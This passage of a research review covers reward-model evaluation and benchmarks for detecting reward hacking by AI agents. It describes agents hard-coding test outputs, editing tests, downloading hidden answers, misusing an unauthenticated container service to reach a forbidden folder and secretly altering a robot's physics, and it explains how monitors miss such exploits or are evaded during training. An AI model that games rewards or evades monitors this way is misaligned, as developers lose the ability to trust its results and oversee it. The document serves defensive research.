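| 20 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

The proxies are equally good at n = 2, because choosing between two answers is exactly what the static test measures. Proxy B reaches its turning point at n = 4 and then gets much worse, while proxy A keeps improving.

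Real reward models make errors like proxy B's. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A static test with few such answers would barely detect this error. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises comparing average proxy and gold scores, because averages miss discrepancies among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most.

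### Results under best-of-n sampling

Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, in subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge. They used each of 113 reward models to select the best of the 16 answers (best-of-16). The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result on the seven tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none. Scores on *RM-Bench* (2024), a static test built around subtle errors and differences of style, also correlate with best-of-n gains in coding and maths.

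This is good evidence for mild selection among very different reward models. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes the correlation higher than it would be among the few leading candidates a developer would seriously consider. Best-of-16 is also only 1.8 nats of optimisation, and rare errors will usually not appear in 16 samples.

Kim and colleagues applied much stronger selection to 14 reward models. For each model, they calculated a "degree of overoptimisation", γ, which is the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They then built 16 static tests from the same maths problems and measured how well each test's scores predicted γ, using r², the squared Pearson correlation, which is the share of the variation in γ that a straight line explains. With one of their two policies and correct answers as the gold standard, r² ranged from 0.03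 to 0.94, depending only on how they built the test.

γ itself was closely related to the policy's accuracy on maths problems after optimisation, with r² above 0.7 even for reinforcement learning. Some of the agreement with the best-of-n results is built in, because γ comes from best-of-n runs on some of the same problems. γ also measures a gap, so it can't show where the turning point lies.

### Results after training

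Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked their static test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against the opinions of users. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model on a reward model's scores.) They used nine reward models to label answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a copy of that model on each set of labels. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. Static accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the final ranking, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with that ranking.

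The 0.77 correlation could owe a lot to chance, because it comes from only nine reward models and Frick and colleagues arrived at it after comparing many metrics and subjects. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95. They also trained with DPO, a direct alignment method, on a fixed batch of answers that each reward model labelled once, so training could not expose new reward-model errors as the policy changed. Frick and colleagues warn that online reinforcement learning may lead to more over-optimisation.

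Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard method of online reinforcement learning, using 17 reward models. Low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of these produced much worse policies despite top static scores. They found the same pattern with other static tests, which predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

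They also report only the best checkpoint from each set of runs. This is reasonable for a developer who can stop training in time, but it leaves out any later decline. Two proxies with equally high peaks would look the same even if the policy trained on one of them collapsed soon afterwards.

Two groups of Princeton researchers found even weaker relations using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in gold score, although the comparison included only six reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score was below 0.4 for every language model,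 and was sometimes negative.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Outcome | Relation to static score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average of seven tests | Pearson 0.87 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-n, up to 1,024 | γ | r² from 0.03 to 0.94, by test design |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | Pearson 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | PPO | Accuracy in maths | r² above 0.83 for a well-designed test |
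| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average of nine tests | Rough signal at the low end, then flat |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Gold gain after one pass through the data | Pearson −0.28 or −0.51, by source of answers |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Gold gain | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Other work from 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three static tests. The training reward rose steadily under both, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models that have to follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. The strong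 PPO result by Kim and colleagues comes from maths, where nobody disputes which answers are right, so it may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

### Why a perfect ranking can train a policy badly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between the scores. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. One proxy scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both proxies rank the answers the same way, but the second pushes the policy towards the best answer only a fiftieth as strongly.

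Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared distance of an answer's score from the policy's mean score on that prompt. It is 0.17 for the first proxy and 0.00007 for the second. Multiplying the second proxy's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. It would not if that proxy also gave extreme scores to answers the policy almost never produces, because those scores would already take up most of the scale. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given gain. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises it tenfold.

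The experiment used five reward models trained on different mixtures of answers and a sixth made by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models. Across all six, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

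The case for variance over accuracy rests heavily on the artificial sixth model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five models in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. With only six points, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The proof that low variance slows training is stronger evidence than the correlation.

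However, the gains in this comparison come from a single pass through the training data, before much over-optimisation could occur, so slow improvement doesn't imply low resilience. In longer runs with imperfect proxies, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence. Variance therefore matters more when the training budget is small, and accuracy matters more when a developer plans a long run.

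Shang and colleagues add that some ranking errors speed up training. In their simplified model, each step pushes an answer's probability up or down in proportion to

(current probability) × (score − average score).

A policy might give an excellent answer (true value 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time and a bad one (−1) otherwise, for an average value of −0.44. Training on the true values pushes each answer by its probability times the difference between its value and the average. That is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one, so the policy drifts towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the excellent answer gets an upward push, but a static test would still count this error against the proxy.

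### What makes a static test more predictive

**Several wrong answers per prompt** help expose overrated ones. In the invented example, suppose the ten best answers count as correct and the ten worst as wrong, and a proxy passes if it scores one random correct answer above all the wrong ones shown. With one wrong answer, both proxies pass 90% of the time. With three, proxy A still passes 90% of the time, but proxy B passes only 70%, because the overrated answer is more likely to be present. With nine, proxy B passes only 10%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, an earlier study of accuracy tests, found that on a fixed budget, adding answers per prompt works better than adding prompts.

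The source of the answers mattered even more to Kim and colleagues. These are some of their results for predicting γ:

| Correct answer | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | One, from a GPT-4 base model | 0.032 |
| Written by a human | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.252 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants of one GPT-4o answer | 0.214 |
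| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.915 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.936 |

Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and machine-written ones 407, because people skip steps. A reward model could therefore pass many items by preferring short answers, without checking the maths. Rewriting the solutions removes that shortcut. Three style variants of one wrong answer add little, since they all contain the same mistake.

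Testing reward models on the policy's own answers can change their ranking. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers (66.0%) and the least accurate on answers from other models (63.0%). The one trained without them scored 58.7% and 76.2%. Reward models that, like this one, were less accurate on the policy's answers and more accurate on other models' answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The advice to draw on many models still holds, because the policy's answers will change during training and a varied set covers more of what it might produce.

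A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt may also be a better predictor than its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its lower results across categories, the correlation with human votes rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. The increase is small for a sample of nine reward models, but the explanation fits the example of proxy B.

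Shang and colleagues tried to correct the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a ranking error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, because such answers generally don't gain probability. It usually predicted the gold gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

Designers can also tune a test too closely to one target. Kim and colleagues found that a test with nearly the highest correlation with γ predicted PPO results less well (r² of 0.74) than another test did (above 0.83), which they compare to Goodhart's law. With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.91, so the difference may be due to chance. They advise using γ as a check and not as the goal, which is sensible even if the difference is due to chance.

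### Choosing between a static test, best-of-n and a full run

A static accuracy test is enough to reject weak reward models. It can also be enough to choose one for mild best-of-n sampling, around n = 16, if the prompts resemble those in the test and the reward models' scores are far apart. A high score is not enough evidence to justify starting a long training run.

A short best-of-n run is worth adding when the leading candidates have similar scores, when users will select from more than about 16 answers, or before any expensive training. The answers should come from the model that the developer intends to optimise. Their gold labels can be reused, so testing another candidate requires only scoring the same answers with it. If an overrated error occurs in one answer in 1,000, it would appear on about 31 of 500 prompts with 64 answers each, and on about 320 with 1,024 answers each.

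Best-of-n can only select answers that the starting model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can make an answer common that was once too rare to appear in any sample. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very improbable answers have little effect on training. However, the probability below which the proof applies shrinks exponentially with training time, so it gives little assurance for long runs.

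Developers therefore need a full training run when they have to find the turning point under reinforcement learning, when the reward model and the policy have different origins, or when a late collapse would do serious damage. Like any resilience test, the run should go past the planned stopping point, and it should use the planned policy, prompts and training method. The best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model varied from one language model to the next. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using a top scorer's recipe, instead of using the published model.

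## Building labelled cases and scoring detectors on them

No resilience test covers everything a system will do in use, so developers also monitor it as it runs. Because they can't measure the true objective on every run, they use a detector, often a language model that reads each trajectory. To test the detector, they need trajectories for which people already know whether optimising the proxy departed from the true objective.

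### Where the gamed cases come from

Agents that nobody has encouraged to cheat provide the most realistic cases, but they may provide very few. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote programs for contest problems. The model could see the tests but not edit them, so the obvious cheat was to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. It never cheated in 160 attempts when the prompt said only that the tests were read-only. With a neutral prompt in a larger pool, it cheated about 1% of the time.

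They then told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and said that shortcut was acceptable. In other runs they also let it edit the tests. About 20% of the 173,561 trajectories in the resulting dataset are gamed. That is plenty of examples, but they may be easier to detect than natural ones because a model with permission to cheat has no incentive to hide it.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, from January 2026, instead introduces TRACE, a dataset of synthetic trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote whole coding sessions with simulated tools, following a list of 54 kinds of exploit. In one session, the assistant raises a time limit rather than speeding up slow code. The prompts asked for subtle exploits, but automatic checks then screened the sessions partly on whether the exploit was detectable, which may have removed the hardest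 cases.

A third approach edits real runs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, recorded agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. They created 128 cases for their benchmark, HackBench, by having a language model insert cheating commands into these runs, such as adding the held-out test data to the training data. The model then altered any later output that those commands would have changed. The designers therefore know exactly which commands are gamed. HackBench also has 41 natural cases, which another model found by screening runs and people then checked. These exclude any exploits that the screening model missed.

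Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Annotators judged that 314 of the 456 (69%) contained reward hacking. Because this percentage applies only to the selected runs, it does not measure how often agents cheat in general.

MALT, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2025, also contains real agent runs, some natural and some prompted. Its labels mark behaviour that could spoil an evaluation, including reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. *RH-Detect* combines parts of MALT, the TRACE dataset and nine other public collections. Most of its 92,761 rows are multiple-choice questions, and its main results cover 5,021 cases from six of the eleven sources.

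| Collection | Size | Gamed cases | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE dataset | 517 trajectories | 268, written by a model | Review by three software engineers |
| MALT, as used in *RH-Detect* | 572 runs | 286, natural and prompted | Human review |
| *RH-Detect*, main results | 5,021 cases | About half, mostly prompted | Labels from the six sources |
| HackBench | 169 trajectories | All: 41 natural, 128 inserted | Known insertions, audited by two models and by people where these disagreed |
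| HackTrace | 173,561 trajectories | 34,273, prompted | A model judge, plus a rule for about a fifth of the cases |
| BenchShield Trajectories | 456 trajectories | 314, natural and elicited | Three annotators |

### Honest cases that could be mistaken for gaming

A detector can score well without recognising gaming if the honest cases differ from the gamed ones in some other way. For example, if every gamed run came from a hard task and every honest run from an easy one, a detector could separate them by difficulty alone. The best remedy is to pair each gamed run with an honest attempt at the same problem.

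In one such pair from the BenchShield collection, the agent has to group billing records that belong to the same customer. In one run it worked out the groups from the records. In the other it found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs submitted valid files and received the same reward, so a detector has to distinguish them by how the agent got its answer.

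Some honest cases should also look suspicious. For the TRACE dataset, Claude wrote honest sessions by taking a particular exploit and writing a session that didn't contain it, but where ruling it out took some effort.

For each gamed run from MALT, *RH-Detect* looks for an honest run by the same model on the same task. If there is none, it looks for one from the same family of tasks, and failing that, it accepts any reviewed honest run. This gives 286 runs of each kind, but the main results leave out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. The published class shares imply that this limit removes 60 honest runs and the 93 longest gamed runs, about a third of the gamed total.

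HackBench can measure whether a monitor finds the right commands in a gamed trajectory. It contains no honest trajectories, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would wrongly flag one.

### Attempts, successes and doubtful cases

Collections differ in how they treat failed attempts to cheat, such as when an agent deletes a failing test but the remaining tests still fail. Jiang and colleagues label the attempt as gamed, while *RH-Detect* keeps failed attempts from one of its newer sources but excludes them from scoring.

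Whether the labels mark attempted or successful shortcuts has a large effect on the detectors trained with them. Jiang and colleagues gave every trajectory two labels, one for attempting a shortcut and one for succeeding, which meant passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. When the model could edit the tests, only 294 of 11,003 attempts in the training data succeeded, so the success labels marked the other 10,709 attempts as honest. Six of the seven detectors trained on these labels usually gave attempts lower suspicion scores than honest work on the same problem, with AUROCs from 13% to 33%. The same detectors had AUROCs between 95% and almost 100% when trained on the attempt labels.

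A developer checking whether a benchmark score is valid may care only about successful attempts to exploit the proxy. Failed attempts also matter when studying what an agent is inclined to do or using the detector in training. Labelling each case for both attempt and success takes little extra work and lets the same cases serve either purpose.

Labelling can also change a headline result. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

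An invented example shows why the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with four honest successes, three cheats and three honest failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 57% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon is the length at which the rate crosses 50%, so these tasks lie beyond the horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Leaving cheats out probably favours the model, because agents may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise do.

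Some cases remain doubtful even after careful reading. Zheng and colleagues use the label "needs_review" for these, alongside labels for gamed and honest cases. Three annotators then review every record independently and settle their disagreements. Designers who keep a doubtful category can show how much it affects a detector's scores. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 clearly gamed cases, wrongly flags 5 of 100 clearly honest ones and flags 10 of 20 doubtful ones. Without the doubtful cases, recall (the share of gamed cases caught) is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If all the doubtful cases are really gamed, recall falls to 83%, and if they are all honest, the false-alarm rate rises to 12.5%.

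Dropping doubtful cases makes a benchmark easier, as it did in Polynomaly. The three engineers who reviewed the TRACE dataset accepted about 81% of the sessions, and rejections were more common for exploits that are a matter of judgement, such as making code needlessly complex to meet a threshold. The engineers agreed well on whether a session contained an exploit (Cohen's kappa was 0.78), but they were reading sessions made to illustrate known exploits.

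Labellers also need to check cases that don't appear gamed. The first screening of HackTrace found 25,860 gamed trajectories. When Jiang and colleagues had the model judge read many of the rest, it found another 8,413, so the screening had missed about a quarter of the final total. A person, helped by a language model, then checked 305 test trajectories without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of them.

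### Holding out whole kinds of exploit

A detector trained on some exploits may recognise only those. To check this, designers have to keep an entire kind of exploit, or at least all the cases from one source, out of the training data, because a random split leaves near-copies of the test cases in training.

*RH-Detect* shows that fine-tuning a detector can help much less on sources left out of its training data. After fine-tuning on examples from all six sources, Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC on other cases from those sources rose from 78% to 99.7%. When training left out each source in turn, the average AUROC on the omitted source rose only from 85.9% to 89.5%. AUROC rose on five sources but fell from 86.9% to 72.9% on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose prompts describe an easily exploited measure. Training on multiple-choice questions gave an AUROC of 99.9% on other multiple-choice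 questions but 49.2%, about chance, on free-form answers.

Leaving out a source removes a whole kind of exploit only if no other source contains it. Of the six sources, only Countdown-Code includes tampering with the code that computes the reward, so leaving it out removes that kind entirely. Hard-coded answers appear in several sources, so a detector can still learn about them when one of those sources is left out. Exploits of the environment, such as patching the program that runs the tests, have at most 43 cases, too few for a precise result.

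### Pooled scores and scores within one problem

AUROC compares pairs of gamed and honest cases, so in a collection built from several sources, the choice of which pairs to count can affect the score. A pooled AUROC compares every gamed case with every honest one, including those from different sources.

Suppose source A has 90 gamed cases and 10 honest ones, and source B has 10 gamed and 90 honest. A detector that can't recognise gaming gives every case from A a score of 1 and every case from B a score of 0. Within each source all scores are tied, so the AUROC is 50%. When the sources are pooled, 81% of the pairs of one gamed and one honest case have the gamed case from A and the honest one from B, which the detector ranks correctly. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 90%.

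The classes are close to balanced in the six sources behind the main results of *RH-Detect*, which rules out such an extreme case, but sources can still differ in how suspicious their transcripts look. Qwen 3.5 Flash has the highest pooled AUROC, 96.2%, but its average over the six sources is 94.3%, behind Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 95.1%. GPT-5 Nano's average is higher than its pooled figure (85.7% against 81.7%), probably because its scores rank cases more reliably within a source than across sources.

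The same problem arises within a source if some tasks are easier to exploit than others. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each programming problem that has both gamed and honest attempts, and average over problems. The correction is large when a few problems contain most of the gamed cases. In their test data with editable tests, three problems account for 80% of the successful exploits. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, had a pooled AUROC of 92.9% at detecting successful exploits but only 73.7% within problems, so much of its apparent skill must have come from recognising the problem.

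### False alarms and base rates

An operator who acts on a detector's scores has to set a threshold for raising an alarm, such as a 50% estimated probability that a run is gamed. The threshold determines the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. The usefulness of the alarms also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are gamed.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs are gamed, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the 200 gamed runs, but also 490 of the 9,800 that are not gamed, so only 27% of its 670 flags are correct.

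*RH-Detect* gives each judge's accuracy and false-alarm rate, from which the recall follows. Applied to the same 10,000 runs, these rates would give:

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89% | 2.2% | 178 | 216 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 90% | 3.5% | 180 | 343 | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85% | 35.3% | 171 | 3,459 | 5% |

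On the benchmark, where about half the cases are gamed, 98% of Gemini's flags are correct. The example uses the same judge, but honest runs there outnumber gamed ones 49 to 1.

For 90% of its flags to be right at this base rate, a detector with 90% recall could raise at most 20 false alarms in 9,800 honest runs, a rate of 0.2%. Most collections are too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 249 honest sessions in the TRACE dataset, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 honest cases with no false alarms.

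A detector with many false alarms can still save work by cutting the number of runs to review from 10,000 to 670. Checking those 670 with a second detector could shorten the list further. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag 162 gamed runs and about 25 honest ones, so 87% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 18 gamed runs that the first detector had caught. But two language models reading the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

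### Finding the exploit in a long run

If a monitor flags only a whole trajectory, the reviewer still has to find the problem. In HackBench the median trajectory has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of the commands is gamed, so the monitor has to identify the gamed commands by number.

Suppose commands 40, 41 and 90 are gamed and the monitor flags 41, 90, 120 and 200. Two of the four flagged commands are gamed, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three gamed commands, so its recall is 67%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 57% here.

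Li and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 for each trajectory and then average them. Claude Opus 5 did best, with a precision of 70%, a recall of 73% and an F1 of 65%. Muse Wonder had an F1 of 61%, and the other six models stayed below 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall, 69%, but a precision of only 55%. GLM-5.2 had written the inserted commands but came last, with an F1 of 32%, so writing them gave it no obvious advantage.

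The scoring is strict and gives no credit to a monitor that names the command just before the gamed one, although a person reading from there would find the exploit at once. Identifying the gamed command is also hard, because on its own it may look like ordinary research unless the reader remembers how the task is graded.

### What different detectors can see

**Model judges** read the transcript, and their performance depends on which parts of it they see. When *RH-Detect* removed the agent's written reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 95.0% on a fixed set of 800 cases, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved from 77.9% to 84.9% on a larger set. The reasoning may have distracted the smaller model or persuaded it too easily. Both models did much worse when shown only the reasoning.

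A cheaper way to check long transcripts is to have one model pick out suspicious passages and another judge them, but the judge can't use evidence that the first model leaves out. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 95.8% when it judged passages it had picked itself, but 87.9% when GPT-5 Nano picked them.

**Controlled changes** to an output can test the evaluator that scores it. The Evaluator Stress Test makes changes that should not affect quality and checks whether the score moves. For example, a model judge might give an answer 6 out of 10, then 8 after someone adds headings and a more confident tone. If a system's scores have risen by about two points while its answers have gained the same features, much of the gain is probably gaming. The method needs no access to the system's reasoning, but its designers have to think of the relevant change and make sure that it doesn't affect quality.

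*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026) uses **reasoning effort** to detect shortcuts. Its method, TRACE (unrelated to the dataset of coding sessions with the same name), cuts the model's reasoning short, forces an answer and checks the reward. A model that has found a shortcut may earn the reward long before it could have solved the problem.

Suppose the experimenter cuts off the reasoning after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. An honest model might pass 0%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the time, an average of 40%. A model that has found the answer in a leaked file might pass 80%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 90% of the time, an average of 87%. The method can work even if the written reasoning never mentions the shortcut. However, honest models also pass early on easy problems, so to be fair the experimenter should again compare against honest attempts at the same problem.

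**Activation monitors** read the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it produces text. A small classifier learns which patterns accompany gaming. Jiang and colleagues compared such monitors with other detectors on the same 239 problems:

| Detector | AUROC within one problem | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge | 78.5% | 36 ms |
| Words in the final files | 95.3% | 0.8 ms |
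| 22 features of the final code and tests | 98.5% | 1.2 ms |
| Activations while the agent writes | 98.7% | 3 ms |
| Activations after a question about honesty | 99.3% | 31 ms |
| Activations while writing, plus the 22 features | 99.7% | 8 ms |

The activation monitors are accurate and fast, but the 98.5% for simple features suggests that most of these exploits are easy to spot. When the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98% of the gamed trajectories. The judge that labelled the trajectories also used a structural comparison of the original and final tests, and some of the features come from that comparison. A detector could therefore score well here by relying on the same evidence as the judge.

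The averages also hide opposite strengths that depend on whether the tests were editable. The prompted judge scored 67% when the tests were editable and 99.5% when they were read-only. Fifteen of the features, used alone, scored 99% with editable tests and 50% with read-only ones. Qwen3-8B is a weak judge by current standards, so the table doesn't show that activation monitors beat the best model judges.

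An activation monitor can raise an alarm before the agent has finished. The best one had an AUROC of 94.9% three quarters of the way through the final turn. But such monitors need access to the network's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

A detector can become a proxy if developers use it in training. Jiang and colleagues subtracted detector scores from the reward while they trained Qwen3-8B. With a strong penalty, their activation monitors cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to below 5%. The word-based detector did badly in the same role. Its AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 96% to 14% by step 240, because the model still cheated but mostly left out the comments that had revealed the cheating. Scores on a fixed collection can't reveal this weakness, so a detector meant for training also needs a test of whether it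 still works when a model is trained against it.

### Can a judge work from the transcript alone?

Two results seem to conflict. In *RH-Detect*, the best judges read only transcripts and reach a pooled AUROC of about 96%. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, the transcript and the final outcome, but no records from the grader or the machine it ran on, and the model was right 36.4% of the time. They conclude that a trajectory alone isn't enough for reliable detection.

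A weaker judge can't explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort, while *RH-Detect* used small, cheap models. The choice of score explains little of it, because the two leading judges in *RH-Detect* were also right on 93% of cases at a fixed threshold.

Differences in the tasks explain part of the gap. About 73% of the cases in *RH-Detect*'s main results come from two collections in which researchers had prompted a model to game short tasks. In one example, a recommendation letter earns points for positive words, and the gamed version piles up superlatives. Such exploits are easy to see in the text, as were the hard-coded answers that EvilGenie's judges could recognise in short programs. On MALT and the TRACE dataset, which contain long sessions with tools, the two leading judges' accuracy fell to between 80% and 83%. Recall fell by 25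 to 28 percentage points for the four strongest judges with results on all six sources. Those sessions are more like the BenchShield cases, but 80% is still far above 36%.

*RH-Detect* and BenchShield differ more in their labels. In most of *RH-Detect*, the labels record how someone produced the text or what its final files contain. The BenchShield annotators could also consult the grader's source code, its outcome records and the environment's configuration, and they counted attempts at gaming as gaming even when they failed.

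In one case an agent wasn't allowed to write to the folder the grader would read. It discovered that the service controlling its container accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the file and gave no reward. The annotators labelled the run as gamed, but a judge that counts only successful exploits as gaming could reasonably disagree because the reward was zero.

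A transcript may lack evidence that the label depends on. For example, it may show an agent editing a file but not whether the grader ever reads that file. Sometimes, though, the transcript contains enough evidence. One agent, given the task of making a simulated robot walk, wrote a program that secretly changed the robot's physical model so that its parts weighed almost nothing. No final copy of the program survived, but one of BenchShield's model auditors identified the exploit from the edits recorded in the transcript.

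None of this explains the score of 36%. The appendix describes the sample as 40 trajectories, with 65% of gamed runs missed and 62.5% of honest ones flagged. These rates fit 40 runs of each kind, with 26 missed and 25 wrongly flagged, which would make 29 of 80 answers right, or 36%. Guessing would get about 40 right on average, and 29 or fewer only about 1% of the time, although the true probability is higher because the runs come from just 26 tasks.

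If the result isn't a fluke, the transcripts contain a signal that the judge interpreted backwards. Reversing its answers would have made it right on 51 of 80. Perhaps honest agents on these tasks talked openly about tests and graders, while some of the gamed runs looked like quiet, competent work. The judge may also have defined gaming differently from the annotators. A lack of evidence alone should push the score towards 50%, rather than below it.

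BenchShield's full system, which has access to the grader and the machine, has a reported accuracy of 96% on the cases where it gave a verdict. Of 144 runs, it judged 121 correctly and 5 wrongly and abstained on the other 18, so it was right on 84% of all runs. The 34 easiest runs used the task's own reference solution. The transcript-only judge had to give a verdict every time and was tested on a different sample, so the difference between 96% and 36% doesn't measure the value of the extra evidence.

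Results on the TRACE dataset call for similar caution. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports a detection rate of 45% for GPT-5.2 on single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. This rate is the average of the F1 scores for gamed and honest sessions, not the share of exploits found. A judge that found 12% of the exploits and raised no false alarms would also score 45%. The results in *RH-Detect* imply that the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified at least two thirds of the same sessions correctly, even if it made no mistakes on MALT. The prompts and scoring differ, and apparently matter more than the strength of the model.

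The clearest test would be to run one judge on the same BenchShield trajectories twice, once with the grader's records and once without, using the same written definition of gaming and allowing it to abstain both times. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the records. Until someone runs this test, neither 96% nor 36% is a good estimate of a judge's accuracy on a new set of long agent runs.

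### Reviewing transcripts in practice

Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by deciding before they start what counts as gaming and whether failed attempts are included. They should give the same definition to the model judge. The infrastructure also has to save the grader's code, its inputs and its outcome records during the run, because nobody can reconstruct all of these from a transcript.

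The review should cover the whole run. In the BenchShield collection, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, after much legitimate work, and the median first success at 76%. Reviewers would miss most exploits if they read only the beginning, and might see nothing wrong if they read only the final answer.

A full BenchShield verdict, including the model auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run. Checking all 10,000 runs in the base-rate example would cost $50,000 to $100,000, while checking only the 670 that a cheaper judge had flagged would cost about $3,400 to $6,700. The 20 gamed runs that the cheaper judge missed would still be among the other 9,330, so part of the budget should go to a random sample of these unflagged runs. A sample of 300 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20. That sample is large enough to show whether the judge misses gaming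 on a large scale, but too small to find the individual cases.

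## Detecting the start of divergence during training

A developer needs to know when answers that exploit the reward became common in a training run, to decide which checkpoint to keep and whether to go on training. Classifying trajectories one at a time doesn't identify that point, because a few of the thousands of answers in a run may exploit the reward from the beginning without doing much harm. A detector for this job takes the record of a whole run, or of the run so far, and returns a step number.

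### Defining the onset

To score that number, designers need a reference onset, set by a rule they stated in advance. Otherwise two people will pick different steps on the same noisy curve, and the detector's output may influence their choice.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies coding models that learn to cheat during training. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that threshold, the paper records its last step as the onset. This keeps every run in the averages, but it makes a run that would have stayed clean look like one that failed at the end. A benchmark should count runs that never reach the threshold separately.

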